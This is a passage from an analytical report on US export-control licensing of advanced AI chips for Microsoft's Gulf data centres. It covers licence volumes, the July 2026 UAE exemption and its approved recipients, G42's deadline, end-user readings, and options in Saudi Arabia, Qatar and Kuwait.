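| Period | Data centres and other capital spending | Local operating costs and cost of sales | Stake in G42 | Total |
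|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2025 | $4.6 billion | $1.2 billion | $1.5 billion | $7.3 billion |
| 2026 to 2029 | $5.5 billion | $2.4 billion | None | $7.9 billion |
| Whole programme | $10.1 billion | $3.6 billion | $1.5 billion | $15.2 billion |

Most of these figures are minimums, but they are consistent with each other. About two thirds of the money is capital spending, which averages $1.5 billion a year in the first period and $1.4 billion a year in the second. The post therefore describes a steady programme more than an accelerating one, though the $10 billion plan of September 2026 may have changed that.

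The post also promised new steps later that week. Two days later, Microsoft and G42 announced 200 megawatts of extra data centre capacity in a joint release carried by Zawya. Khazna, a G42 subsidiary, would deliver it, and the first part would start operating before the end of 2026.

### How many chips the licences cover

Licences from the Biden administration allowed Microsoft to build up the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the UAE, using A100, H100 and H200 chips. In September 2025, the Commerce Department approved further licences for Nvidia's newer GB300s, equivalent to another 60,400 A100s, which brought the total to 81,900.

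Some accounts did not distinguish between chip equivalents and actual chips. An Associated Press story in Fortune, *Microsoft to send Nvidia's top AI chips to the UAE* (2025), put the September licences at more than 60,000 Nvidia chips. The Abu Dhabi Media Office gave a total of over 80,000 "A100-class chips" and did not mention the GB300, which supplies almost three quarters of the computing power.

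The real number of GB300s is far smaller. An A100 has a total processing performance (TPP), the score that the EAR use, of 4,992. Nvidia sells the GB300 in racks of 72 GPUs, and NVIDIA gives a rack's 4-bit speed without sparsity as 1,080 petaflops, or 15,000 trillion operations a second for each GPU. Multiplied by four bits, that is a TPP of 60,000. The September licences would then cover

60,400 × 4,992 ÷ 60,000 ≈ 5,000 GPUs.

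At 8 or 16 bits the GB300 has a smaller advantage over the A100, so the same number of A100-equivalents buys more GPUs.

| Number format | Speed of one GB300 GPU without sparsity (trillion operations a second) | TPP | A100-equivalents per GPU | GPUs licensed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 15,000 | 60,000 | 12.0 | About 5,000 |
| 8-bit | 5,000 | 40,000 | 8.0 | About 7,500 |
| 16-bit | 2,500 | 40,000 | 8.0 | About 7,500 |

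The EAR use the highest score, which points to 5,000. A comparison of training speed would more naturally use the 8-bit or 16-bit scores, which give 7,500.

Sparsity makes the GPU count easy to get wrong. Nvidia lists 720 petaflops at 8 bits for the rack, or 10,000 trillion operations a second per GPU, and a footnote on one of its pages says this is without sparsity. If so, the GB300 would have a TPP of 80,000, and 60,400 A100-equivalents would be only about 3,800 GPUs. The footnote is probably a mistake, because it would make the GB300 more than twice as fast at 8 bits as the closely related B200, which reaches 4,500 trillion operations a second. The table therefore assumes that Nvidia's 8-bit and 16-bit figures include sparsity, and halves them. Using whole-number arithmetic gives an even less plausible result of more than 100,000 GPUs, because Nvidia lists a lower 8-bit integer speed for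 the GB300 than for the A100.

Microsoft does not say which method it used. It must know the actual number of chips, since a licence gives the quantity in the units commonly used in the trade. The post does not give the mix of models for the Biden-era chips, so their number could be anywhere from about 6,800, if they were all H200s, to 21,500, if they were all A100s.

The chips covered by these licences could fill only a small part of the new building. Between 5,000 and 7,500 GPUs would take up 70 to 105 racks. At roughly 140 kilowatts a rack, they would draw 10 to 15 megawatts before cooling, less than a tenth of the 200 megawatts that Microsoft and G42 announced. Some of the remaining power will go to cooling and ordinary servers, but Microsoft would need many more chips than BIS licensed in September 2025 to use most of the capacity for AI.

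### From announcement to running chips

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 17 November 2023 | Exporters begin to need a licence to send advanced AI chips to the UAE |
| 15 April 2024 | Microsoft announces its $1.5 billion investment in G42 |
| September 2024 | The US government approves chips for a Microsoft-run site in the UAE |
| September 2025 | The Commerce Department approves the GB300 licences |
| 3 November 2025 | Microsoft discloses both sets of licences; the earlier chips are already in the UAE |
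| 5 November 2025 | Microsoft and G42 announce the 200 megawatts |
| End of 2026 | Deadline for the first part of the 200 megawatts to start operating |

Microsoft (2024) announced the G42 partnership about five months before the first approval in the table. That approval became public only in December 2024, when Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported it, citing unnamed sources. They said the licence barred staff from China and other arms-embargoed countries from the site, and barred the training of models for them. Axios also reported that worries about chips reaching China had delayed the approval. This is the clearest evidence that licensing delayed Microsoft, but it does not show how long the delay was, because neither Microsoft nor BIS has published the application date.

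Microsoft said it was the first company to get licences from the Trump administration in 2025 to ship GPUs to the UAE. If so, the Commerce Department approved no such licences for any company for more than seven months, from late January to September. The pause in licensing and the abandonment of the AI Diffusion Rule both happened in that period. A company with an empty, powered building in Abu Dhabi that summer would have had to wait for a US licence before shipping GPUs there.

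Microsoft may have been in that position, since it had run data centres in the UAE since 2019 and could have put new chips into existing halls. The licence matters less for new buildings, because a company can apply for it during construction. At least part of the 200 megawatts was due to take more than a year from announcement to first operation. A five-month review adds no delay in that case, provided the company is willing to start building before it knows whether it will get the licence. Microsoft could afford to take that risk. A smaller company that needs to borrow against the finished data centre might have to wait for the licence before it could start.

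## Shipping to the UAE without a licence since July 2026

Since 10 July 2026, Microsoft has been able to send advanced AI chips to its own data centres in the UAE without applying for a licence. BIS made the change in a final rule published in the Federal Register on 14 July (91 FR 43034). It did not have to invite public comments first because the Export Control Reform Act exempts such rules from that requirement.

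Although the rule moved the UAE into group A:5, an exporter can ship advanced computing items there without a licence only if the ultimate consignee and all end users are on the approved list, Supplement No. 8 to part 740 of the EAR. If Microsoft's Emirati subsidiary ordered 100 servers and planned to give five to a local university that was not on the list, the supplier would need a licence for at least those five.

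The purchaser does not have to be on the list. A bank could buy servers and lease them to Microsoft, as long as Microsoft's subsidiary receives and uses them. But if Microsoft bought servers for an unlisted company to use, the supplier would need a licence. In *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*, Egan, Leiter and colleagues tell exporters to check the ultimate consignee and every end user, "not just the purchaser".

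Under this exemption, the licence requirement does not apply to approved recipients. Because this is not a licence exception, their suppliers avoid the extra conditions that come with many licence exceptions. Supplement No. 8 also sets no limit on quantity, so Microsoft can now exceed the 81,900 A100-equivalents covered by its earlier licences without asking BIS. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Eases Export Controls on the UAE* (2026) advises exporters to check whether shipments with existing licences or pending applications could now go ahead under a licence exception instead.

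### Why BIS made an exception for the UAE

BIS gave two main reasons in its announcement, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026). The UAE is a Major Defense Partner of the United States, a status it received in September 2024 and at first shared only with India. It also supported Operation Epic Fury, the American military operation against Iran. BIS did not describe that support in detail. The Wall Street Journal (2026) reported that the UAE had carried out dozens of airstrikes on Iran, intercepted hundreds of missiles and kept oil moving through the Strait of Hormuz.

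Investment was also a factor. BIS put the UAE's direct investment in the United States at more than $1 trillion, and said the UAE had reaffirmed a promise to match its AI investments at home with investments in American AI infrastructure. The two governments had agreed on this in May 2025. Unlike some of the 2025 chip licences, the July rule does not make matching investment a condition of any shipment, so the United States now relies on the UAE government to keep the promise.

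BIS separately addressed whether chips might reach China, citing the UAE's own trade controls and the export control officer BIS stations there. It evidently did not think these were enough to justify exempting the whole country, since it kept the licence requirement for every recipient it had not approved by name or as a government agency. The exemption looks like a reward for an ally, limited to recipients BIS trusted.

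### Who is on the list

| Approved recipients | Advanced chips without a licence | Strategic Trade Authorization | Subsidiaries | End date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the Ministry of Defense and the armed forces | Yes | Yes | State-owned corporations excluded | None |
| G42 (including G42 Cloud Technology) and Core42 | Yes | No | No general approval | 6 April 2027 |
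| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI | Yes | Yes | Included | None |

Strategic Trade Authorization (STA) is a licence exception for sensitive goods, including some military items and satellites, going to trusted countries. It normally comes with A:5 status, but BIS restricted it in the UAE to recipients on the list. It is of modest use to Microsoft. BIS mentioned thermal imaging cameras, which can need a licence and which a company might install to guard a data centre.

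The approval for government agencies does not cover state-owned corporations, or companies working for an agency under a contract or grant. The exclusion of state-owned corporations matters because the state owns much of the UAE's economy. BIS did not say whether "government agencies of the UAE" means only federal bodies or also the departments of the seven emirates, such as Abu Dhabi and Dubai, which run many public services. An exporter supplying a Dubai city department should probably ask BIS before shipping.

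BIS approved all the subsidiaries of the eight American companies, but it did not do this for G42. G42's entry names one subsidiary, G42 Cloud Technology. Core42, the group's cloud and AI infrastructure company, has its own entry. BIS would have had little reason to name these two if it had meant to approve the whole group. Khazna, the G42 subsidiary that is building the 200 megawatts announced with Microsoft in 2025, is not on the list as published in July, so the safer reading is that it needs a licence to receive advanced chips itself.

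Even an American cloud company needs a licence for the UAE unless it is one of the eight on the list or BIS adds it. Nvidia is not on the list, but it can still supply the companies that are, because an exporter needs no approval of its own.

### How other companies can apply

A company that wants to join the list asks BIS for an advisory opinion, which is normally used to ask how a rule applies. The Secretary of Commerce then has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The decision also specifies whether the company may receive chips, use STA, or both. BIS must notify the company within five days and, if it is approved, start adding it to the list.

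In principle, this is much better than applying for licences. One approval covers every later shipment, with no limit on quantity. The Departments of Defense and Energy, which can each object to a licence application, have no set role. But the 30-day limit covers only the decision, and the rule sets no deadline for BIS to finish changing the list. As with a licence, missing the deadline doesn't lead to automatic approval.

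Greenberg Traurig, another law firm, called the process "undefined". BIS said it would consider a company's ability to comply with the rules and its record of doing so, but had given applicants no guidance on what to submit. The section of the EAR that it told them to follow covers advisory opinions in general. A company therefore has to guess how much to disclose about its owners, customers and security.

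BIS left MGX, an Abu Dhabi technology investment company, off the list but wrote that it "intends to favorably review" licence applications involving the company for chips and servers going to the UAE. This statement appears only in the preamble, the explanation that precedes the legal text. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) stresses that the statement authorises nothing by itself. A supplier still has to apply for each licence and wait for a decision, though it can expect a more favourable review than most applicants.

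### Why G42's approval runs out in April 2027

G42 and Core42 are the only recipients whose approval has an end date. In the preamble, BIS wrote that the companies would have to apply again if they "fail to become U.S. companies on or before April 6, 2027". But the legal text does not include that test. Under a note in Supplement No. 8, the approval ends automatically on that date unless BIS issues a notice.

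Under the legal text, G42's approval would still end if the company became American in March 2027 and BIS did nothing. BIS could also extend the approval by notice while G42 remained entirely Emirati. BIS seems to expect the change of nationality in return for an extension.

BIS did not define "become U.S. companies", as Morgan Lewis points out. Under the easiest reading, G42 could register a new parent company in a state such as Delaware, which might change little about who runs it. A stricter test would depend on where the group has its headquarters. This is perhaps the most natural reading, because BIS uses headquarters to identify the American companies in the same rule, and the headquarters of the ultimate parent to identify Chinese-owned ones elsewhere. BIS could also require American investors to own most of the shares. That would be the hardest for Abu Dhabi to accept, because G42's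 chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother.

In July 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that G42 was considering selling some shares to American investors, according to a summary in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026). By September, G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. Another option was to set up a new company in the United States. G42 had made no final decision, and it declined to comment on confidential discussions.

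Microsoft and the private equity firm Silver Lake already own shares in G42, but BIS evidently does not think this makes G42 a US company.

The other way to stay on the list is to apply again through the 30-day route. If the Secretary and BIS each took the full time allowed, a request made on 2 March 2027 could get a decision on 1 April and a notice on 6 April. BIS would still have to add the companies to the list again, so G42 would be wise to apply weeks earlier. The deadline in the rule is 6 April, 270 days after the rule took effect, though Egan and colleagues give it as 10 April.

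If the approval lapses, suppliers can go back to applying for licences to ship to G42, and the rule does not require G42 to return chips it already has. While it still needed licences, before July 2026, G42 was already building a planned 1-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, and it received clearance for 35,000 GB300-class systems in November 2025. TNW therefore goes too far in arguing that no operator can finance data centres of several gigawatts on access it must repeatedly re-earn. But lenders may well charge more, or wait, if they cannot tell whether the next chips will arrive.

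### Who counts as an end user

The exemption depends on approval of "all end users", so exporters need to know whether cloud customers count as end users. On a narrow reading, the EAR's definition excludes customers who use the chips without receiving them, which would make Microsoft the only end user of its servers.

The narrow reading of "end user" fits the list best. Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle all rent computing power to other companies, and almost none of their customers are on Supplement No. 8. If every customer counted as an end user, these companies could hardly use the exemption for an ordinary cloud service. Customers outside the UAE would be even more of a problem, because BIS required end users to be approved entities "in the UAE". BIS said it wanted to help American companies build data centres there, so it is unlikely to have approved them on terms that ruled out most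 of their business.

There is a case for a broader reading. BIS deliberately withheld approval from state-owned corporations and government contractors. If remote customers never count as end users, a state-owned company could use as many chips as it liked, provided Microsoft housed them. The word "all" also suggests that BIS expected some shipments to have several end users, but this is weak evidence because those could just be companies sharing a delivery.

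A middle position would treat a customer as receiving the servers if it has particular machines to itself for a long period and decides what they do, since that is closer to receiving them than renting an hour on whichever machine is free. The rule does not make this distinction, but an exporter might reasonably worry that BIS would.

The wording is less certain for the stronger chips because BIS amended the legal text only for the weaker 3A090.b chips. For the stronger ones, the phrase "all end users" appears only in the preamble. Covington expects BIS to apply the same condition to both kinds of chip.

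### Five ways to install chips in the UAE

The table applies only to shipments that comply with part 744 of the EAR, which restricts certain users and uses even when the recipient has approval.

| Arrangement | Likely ultimate consignee | Licence needed before 6 April 2027? | If G42's approval lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's chips in its own hall | Microsoft's subsidiary | No | No change |
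| Microsoft's chips in a G42-group building | Microsoft's subsidiary, if it takes delivery | No | No change |
| G42's chips, rented by Microsoft | G42 or Core42 | No | New shipments need one |
| A dedicated cluster for a state oil company | The oil company or Microsoft | Yes if the oil company receives the chips; unclear if Microsoft keeps them | No change |
| A ministry's own servers | The ministry | No | No change |

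The simplest arrangement is for Microsoft to run its own chips in its own data hall. BIS has approved Microsoft's Emirati subsidiary both to receive the servers and to run them. The only real doubt is whether customers also count as end users, and under the narrow reading of that term, customers of an ordinary shared cloud service do not. Microsoft would still need a licence to sell old servers to a local dealer, even though the chips arrived without one, because the dealer would be an unapproved recipient.

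When Microsoft rents data centre space from Khazna, a G42 group company, the need for a licence depends more on who takes delivery of the servers than on who the landlord is. If Khazna supplies the hall, power and cooling, and Microsoft's subsidiary receives and operates the servers, Khazna is neither the ultimate consignee nor an end user and does not need approval. But if Khazna accepts the servers as the main recipient and runs them on Microsoft's behalf, it may be the ultimate consignee, and the supplier would then need a licence. Microsoft can avoid most of this risk if its contracts and shipping papers make clear that its own subsidiary receives and controls the servers, and if that is what happens in practice.

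If Microsoft rents chips that G42 owns, it makes little difference until April 2027 whether the end user is G42, Microsoft or both, because BIS has approved both companies. But the owner must be one of the listed companies. If Khazna bought and received the chips, the supplier would need a licence from the start.

After G42's approval lapses, suppliers would need a licence to ship new servers to G42, even if Microsoft rented all of them, but not to ship them to the same building for Microsoft to receive and run. Microsoft therefore has a reason to buy its own chips and rent only the space. The parties might also try to avoid the licence requirement by having G42 buy the servers and Microsoft take delivery, since a purchaser needs no approval. BIS might not accept this if G42 kept real control of the servers.

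The chips already installed could also raise licensing problems. If Microsoft gave up its lease in 2028 and G42 began using the servers for its own work, G42 might need authorisation. The handover could count as a transfer to a new end user if Microsoft had been the only end user until then.

If a state-owned oil company buys a few hundred AI servers to study underground rock formations and puts them in its own building, the supplier needs a licence, because BIS excluded state-owned corporations from the government's approval. The shipment probably also needs a licence if Microsoft owns the servers but installs them on the oil company's premises for that company's sole use, since the oil company would then both have the machines and use them.

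Whether anyone needs a licence is much less clear if Microsoft keeps the servers in its own hall and reserves them for the oil company under a five-year contract. On the narrow reading, Microsoft is the only end user and nobody needs a licence. On the middle reading, the oil company is also an end user, and it lacks approval. The exclusion of state-owned corporations would mean little if Microsoft could get round it with a contract like this, so a cautious exporter would ask BIS first or apply for a licence. The oil company could also apply to join the list. BIS did not include state-owned corporations automatically, but the rule does not bar them from applying.

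A federal ministry that receives and runs its own servers is an approved consignee and end user, so its supplier needs no licence. That approval does not extend to the ministry's contractors, so a supplier would need a licence to deliver the servers to an unlisted contractor's data centre, even if only the ministry used them. If the contractor's engineers looked after the servers inside the ministry, the ministry would probably still be the consignee and end user. The ministry could also choose Core42 or Microsoft as its contractor, since both have approval, though Core42's may end in April.

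### How far the change goes

Reuters reported in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips* (Freifeld, 2026) that only the UAE government and approved companies would get the chips without licences. Other news coverage often made the rule sound like a general lifting of restrictions. For example, Il Foglio's headline was *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026), but there was no ban to lift, since BIS had already licensed chips for both Microsoft and G42. The article itself is more accurate, describing an end to separate licences for G42, with no publicly stated limit on quantity.

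Through much of July, law firms cautioned against reading the rule too broadly. Greenberg Traurig warned that, "despite headlines suggesting broad new access", some Emirati companies might gain little in the near term. Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* says the rule gives more recipients access to licence exceptions but leaves the underlying controls in place.

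BIS promoted STA as a way to ship oil and gas production equipment to the UAE without licences, but the only companies it approved in July were the eight American technology companies. Even a state-owned oil producer would have to apply for approval.

BIS expected the new licence exceptions to reduce licence applications by only about 50 a year, compared with the roughly 30,500 it processed worldwide in 2025. The estimate is a poor measure of the effect on AI, because it may not include the separate chip exemption and a single application can cover thousands of chips.

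The law firms were right about most companies in the UAE, but the headlines were more accurate about those building the largest AI data centres. Several of those companies are on the list. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* criticises the rule for giving the Emirati government and G42 "near-unfettered access" to the best American AI technology. That phrase fairly describes the quantities they can buy until April, but it overlooks G42's deadline and the remaining restrictions on who can use the technology and for what.

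Microsoft no longer has to wait for a licence for most of its UAE projects under the rule. Its approval has no end date, but BIS added the company to the list without consulting the public and could remove it the same way. Microsoft would then have to apply for licences again to finish filling its data centres with chips.

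## Supplying data centres in Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait

The exemption that lets Microsoft send advanced chips to the UAE applies only to that country. Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait are still in country group D:4, so Microsoft needs a licence to send a chip such as the B200 to any of them, even to its own subsidiary. A licence for a data centre in Riyadh would not cover one in Doha. Microsoft also cannot avoid the requirement by sending servers to Dubai first, because moving them on to Saudi Arabia is a reexport, which needs permission too.

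| Country | Public chip licence for Microsoft | Other large chip authorisation | Agreement with the US on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | None | Humain: equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s | AI partnership, November 2025 |
| Qatar | None | None public | Pax Silica declaration, January 2026 |
| Kuwait | None | None public | None public |

The gaps in the table are only weak evidence that no licences exist. US law generally keeps licence applications confidential, and companies have little reason to announce a licence early. Microsoft received licences for the UAE in September 2025, for example, but did not disclose them until November.

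Microsoft may also have advanced chips in Qatar that never needed a licence. It opened its Doha region in 2022, and exporters did not need a licence to send chips such as the A100 to Qatar until 17 November 2023. Microsoft has not said whether it shipped any there before that date.

### What the three governments have agreed with Washington

Saudi Arabia signed an AI partnership with the United States in November 2025, while Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman was visiting Washington. The White House said the partnership would give the kingdom access to American AI systems and protect US technology from foreign influence. In its summary, the White House did not specify a number of chips or promise to move Saudi Arabia out of Country Group D:4. The partnership may make licences easier to get, but suppliers still have to apply for them.

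In January 2026, Qatar signed the non-binding declaration of Pax Silica, a US-led effort to secure the AI supply chain from minerals to data centres. The UAE signed it the same week and received its exemption six months later, but Qatar is still waiting for one.

Kuwait does not appear to have a published agreement with the United States on advanced chips or their protection.

Military ties also do not explain very well why BIS exempted the UAE but not Saudi Arabia, Qatar or Kuwait. The United States made Kuwait a Major Non-NATO Ally in 2004 and Qatar one in 2022, and President Trump announced the same status for Saudi Arabia in November 2025. That status eases some defence purchases and cooperation. BIS justified the UAE's exemption partly by a different status, Major Defense Partner, but also by the UAE's support in the war with Iran and its investment in the United States. The other three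 governments would probably need to offer something similar to get an exemption.

### Humain's authorisation for 35,000 chips

Humain is Saudi Arabia's national AI company. The Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, owns 51% of it, and the oil company Aramco owns the other 49%, according to Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* (2026).

On 19 November 2025, the US Commerce Department authorised Humain and the UAE's G42 each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, roughly five to seven times the number that Microsoft's September 2025 licences probably covered. The department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* says both companies must meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and that BIS will monitor compliance, but it does not list the requirements. BIS was still "engaging with the companies" about them, so it may have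 announced the approvals before settling all the terms.

The word "equivalent" suggests that Humain can buy other models with the same total computing power, though the department did not publish a conversion method. It is also slightly unclear whether the 35,000 figure counts GPUs or modules. Nvidia's GB300 module combines one ordinary processor with two GPUs, so 35,000 modules would contain 70,000 GPUs. The statement calls the GB300s "chips", which suggests a total of 35,000 GPUs.

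Earlier the same day, Humain had said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, according to *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026). The 35,000 chips authorised are about 6% of that.

*US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026), a policy memo from the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, describes the approvals as a regulatory precedent. They show that BIS will license the most powerful chips for Saudi Arabia in large numbers, and to a state-owned company. But they are a less useful precedent for an ordinary applicant, because they followed a state visit and agreements between governments.

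### Humain's plan for 84 megawatts

In October 2026 Humain said it would expand its work with Nvidia by up to 84 megawatts, or about 27,000 GPUs. According to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026), Humain plans to start installing Blackwell Ultra chips (the GB300's generation) before the end of the year and Vera Rubin chips (the next generation) in 2027. It did not give a contract value.

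The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reported that the new capacity includes 50 megawatts for a US customer. Humain has not named the customer. At the plan's average of 3.1 kilowatts per GPU, 50 megawatts is enough for about 16,000 GPUs, leaving about 11,000 for everyone else.

The plan might seem to fit within the 35,000-chip authorisation, but it probably doesn't if many of the chips are Vera Rubins. Nvidia rates a Rubin GPU at 35,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second for training, compared with 15,000 trillion for a GB300 GPU. If BIS counts equivalents this way, each Rubin uses up 2.33 GB300s, and a mix of 27,000 GPUs reaches the limit at

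21,000 + (6,000 × 2.33) ≈ 35,000.

Humain's allowance would therefore cover at most about 6,000 Rubins, even if Humain had used none of it. Nvidia gives a higher speed for running finished models, 50,000 trillion operations a second, which would lower the maximum to about 3,400. Hancock reports that large-scale installation will begin in mid-2027, when Humain expects to be using Rubins. Unless BIS has already approved more chips without announcing it, Humain will probably need another authorisation to finish the plan.

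In November 2025 Elon Musk announced a 500-megawatt data centre with Humain for his AI company, xAI. By September 2026, Humain and the developer DataVolt had begun building the first 100 megawatts of a planned 1.5-gigawatt campus at Oxagon, on the Red Sea, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). Telecompaper's *Nebius signs up for Humain, DataVolt project at Oxagon mega campus* reported that Nebius, a cloud company based in Amsterdam, had signed a preliminary agreement to take up to half of that first phase. Its share would also be up to 50 megawatts, but its Dutch headquarters make it a poor match for the unnamed US customer.

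Humain is targeting a total of 3 gigawatts by 2030. At 3.1 kilowatts per GPU, the 35,000 authorised chips would need about 110 megawatts, less than 4% of that target.

Humain's borrowing also shows that it is preparing for many more chips than it is buying. *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) describes two loan agreements that Humain signed with Saudi Arabia's National Infrastructure Fund on 8 November 2026. One provides up to $293 million for GPUs drawing about 25 megawatts. The other provides up to $373 million for substations and power lines that could serve up to 1 gigawatt, 40 times as much. Building the grid connection first makes some sense, because Humain doesn't need a US licence for it and can use it for years. But most of its capacity will be of little use for AI unless Humain gets more licences or customers bring their own licensed chips.

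### What is known about Qatar and Kuwait

Qai, Microsoft's national AI partner in Qatar, belongs to the country's sovereign wealth fund. In December 2025 Qai formed a $20 billion joint venture with the Canadian investment company Brookfield to build AI infrastructure in Qatar and abroad. No publicly disclosed US licence covers advanced chips for Qai.

The telecoms company Ooredoo, also Qatari, agreed in June 2024 to put Nvidia technology in its data centres in several countries, including Qatar and Kuwait. Ooredoo declined to specify the chips. The supplier would have needed licences for both countries if they were 3A090.a chips, but might not have needed them for weaker chips.

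Microsoft has not published a site or a size for its planned cloud region in Kuwait. It opened an innovation and digital transformation centre there on 15 November 2026, according to Arab Times' *Kuwait PM attends opening of Microsoft's digital innovation center* (2026). The centre is not evidence of progress on the cloud region, since staff can demonstrate AI services there using chips in another country.

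### Applying for its own licences

The most direct option is for Microsoft to apply for licences and install its own chips. It would keep control of the machines and, within the licence conditions, choose which customers to serve. It already has experience running licensed chips in the UAE.

Humain's approval ought to help Microsoft in Saudi Arabia. If BIS will license 35,000 of the best chips for a Saudi state company, it would struggle to justify refusing Microsoft a few thousand. The counterargument is that Humain's chips were part of a wider bargain between the two governments, and Microsoft's application might get less political attention.

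The main drawback of licensing is delay, which matters more in some countries than in others. Microsoft finished building its three Saudi sites in 2024, so any halls it has set aside for advanced chips earn less while it waits for a licence. In Kuwait, a wait of several months would matter little because construction would take longer, but Microsoft has to choose a site before it can apply.

If demand in Riyadh were twice what Microsoft expected, Microsoft would need another licence for the extra chips, whereas in Dubai it could order more without one. This gives Microsoft a reason to put its next servers in the UAE even if demand is equal in both countries.

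### Getting approval for a whole site

BIS also has a validated end-user programme, which it extended to data centres in 2024. Under the programme, BIS approves a recipient in advance, and suppliers can then ship to it repeatedly without individual licences. Approval would let Microsoft supply a site in Saudi Arabia or Qatar almost as freely as it supplies its sites in the UAE, in return for strict security terms and inspections.

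The application is demanding because a committee of officials from several departments must approve a site unanimously, whereas a disputed licence application can go to a majority vote. Microsoft would also need the host government to cooperate and accept visits by US officials. Applying makes more sense for a large site that Microsoft expects to fill over several years than for a few racks in Kuwait.

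The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have made this option much more attractive. It created a "universal" status that let an approved company from the United States or certain allied countries build data centres around the world with a single authorisation, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. BIS rescinded most of that rule in November 2026, so Microsoft should confirm the current terms with BIS before planning a site around the programme.

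### Renting from a local operator

Microsoft could rent chips from an operator that holds the export licence. In Saudi Arabia the obvious choice is Humain, which has an authorisation, money for a grid connection and state backing. Microsoft would not have to buy servers and might start sooner. It already rents large amounts of computing power from specialist companies elsewhere.

According to Al-Eqtisadiah's *مايكروسوفت لـ "الاقتصادية" : إطلاق منطقة سحابية في السعودية خلال نوفمبر* (2026), Microsoft's announced partnership with Humain involves supplying services to Humain and offering ALLaM, an Arabic language model, on Microsoft's own platforms. Smith's statement that Microsoft would not invest in Humain does not rule out Microsoft renting from it.

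Humain's authorisation would not automatically cover a large tenant. A licence can limit who uses the chips, and if Microsoft took over whole racks for years, BIS might regard it as an end user that the licence should name. Humain would have to check the licence's conditions and perhaps ask BIS to change them. BIS would be unlikely to object to Microsoft itself but might want to know about Microsoft's customers.

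Capacity is another problem. Humain has reserved 50 of its 84 new megawatts for one customer, and Microsoft would have to compete with Saudi companies for the rest. Microsoft would also depend on a company that sells its own AI services. If BIS stopped further shipments because Humain broke its licence conditions, Microsoft would suffer too.

In November 2025 Microsoft signed a memorandum with the Public Investment Fund and SITE, a Saudi state-owned technology company, to explore "sovereign cloud" services, which keep data and operations under national control. If SITE received the servers, the supplier would need a licence naming SITE as the ultimate consignee, even if it already had one for Microsoft's own subsidiary.

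This option hardly exists yet in Qatar or Kuwait, where no local operator has a public licence for the most powerful chips.

### Installing weaker chips

Microsoft could avoid individual licences by choosing weaker chips. The licence exception Advanced Computing Authorized covers chips such as the L40 for most recipients in the three countries, and the H20 falls below the 3A090 thresholds. The checks on who uses the chips and for what purpose still apply.

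Weak chips are an inefficient way to get a lot of computing power. Matching the 8-bit performance of a rack of 72 GB300 GPUs takes about 1,000 L40s. The L40s alone would draw around 300 kilowatts, compared with about 140 for the whole GB300 rack. L40s also lack the fast chip-to-chip links that developers need to train large models.

The gap between the chips is smaller for answering questions, which often depends more on how fast a chip can read its memory than on how fast it can do arithmetic. A GB300 GPU can do about 17 times as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H20, but it reads memory only about twice as fast, at 8,000 gigabytes a second compared with 4,000. A few hundred H20s could therefore provide a useful local service. However, Nvidia designed the H20 for China, and Microsoft might have trouble buying enough of them. BIS could also lower the thresholds, as it effectively did in 2023 when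 it extended its controls to the A800.

The AI Diffusion Rule's licence exception for small numbers of the best chips appears to be gone. It covered up to 26.9 million TPP per recipient each year, or about 450 GB300 GPUs, which might have suited a small region such as Kuwait. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS removed a number of the rule's licence exceptions in November 2026, and the only one the firm lists as retained is for chip manufacturing.

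### Serving customers from the UAE or farther away

Microsoft could put its most powerful chips in the UAE, where it needs no licence, and sell their use to customers in Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait, who do not need to be near the chips. Riyadh is about 870 kilometres from Dubai, and light covers that distance in optical fibre in a little over four milliseconds. Even if a real cable route took three times as long, few people would notice the delay in an answer that takes several seconds to write.

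This is the quickest option and probably the cheapest, and much of Microsoft's business may not need anything more local. In a study sponsored by Microsoft, the research firm IDC forecasts that Microsoft, its partners and its cloud customers will generate $44 billion in new revenue for the Saudi economy between 2027 and 2030. IDC attributes only 13.4% of that, about $5.9 billion, to the new Saudi region. A sponsored forecast deserves some scepticism, but Microsoft had no obvious reason to understate the region's importance.

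Data-residency rules, which require certain data to stay in a country, limit this option. Saudi Arabia's central bank expects banks to use cloud services inside the kingdom unless it approves an exception. Saudi rules for government data are also strict, but the country's general privacy law lets companies send personal data abroad under certain conditions. Kuwait's telecoms regulator sorts data into four tiers and generally requires data in the more sensitive tiers to stay in the country. Qatar's general privacy law is more permissive, though its central bank has stricter rules for financial companies.

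Microsoft can't solve this by storing the files locally and running only the model abroad. If a bank in Riyadh asks a model in Dubai to summarise a loan application, it has to send the text of the application to Dubai. The bank could remove names and account numbers first, but that takes work and might make the answer less useful.

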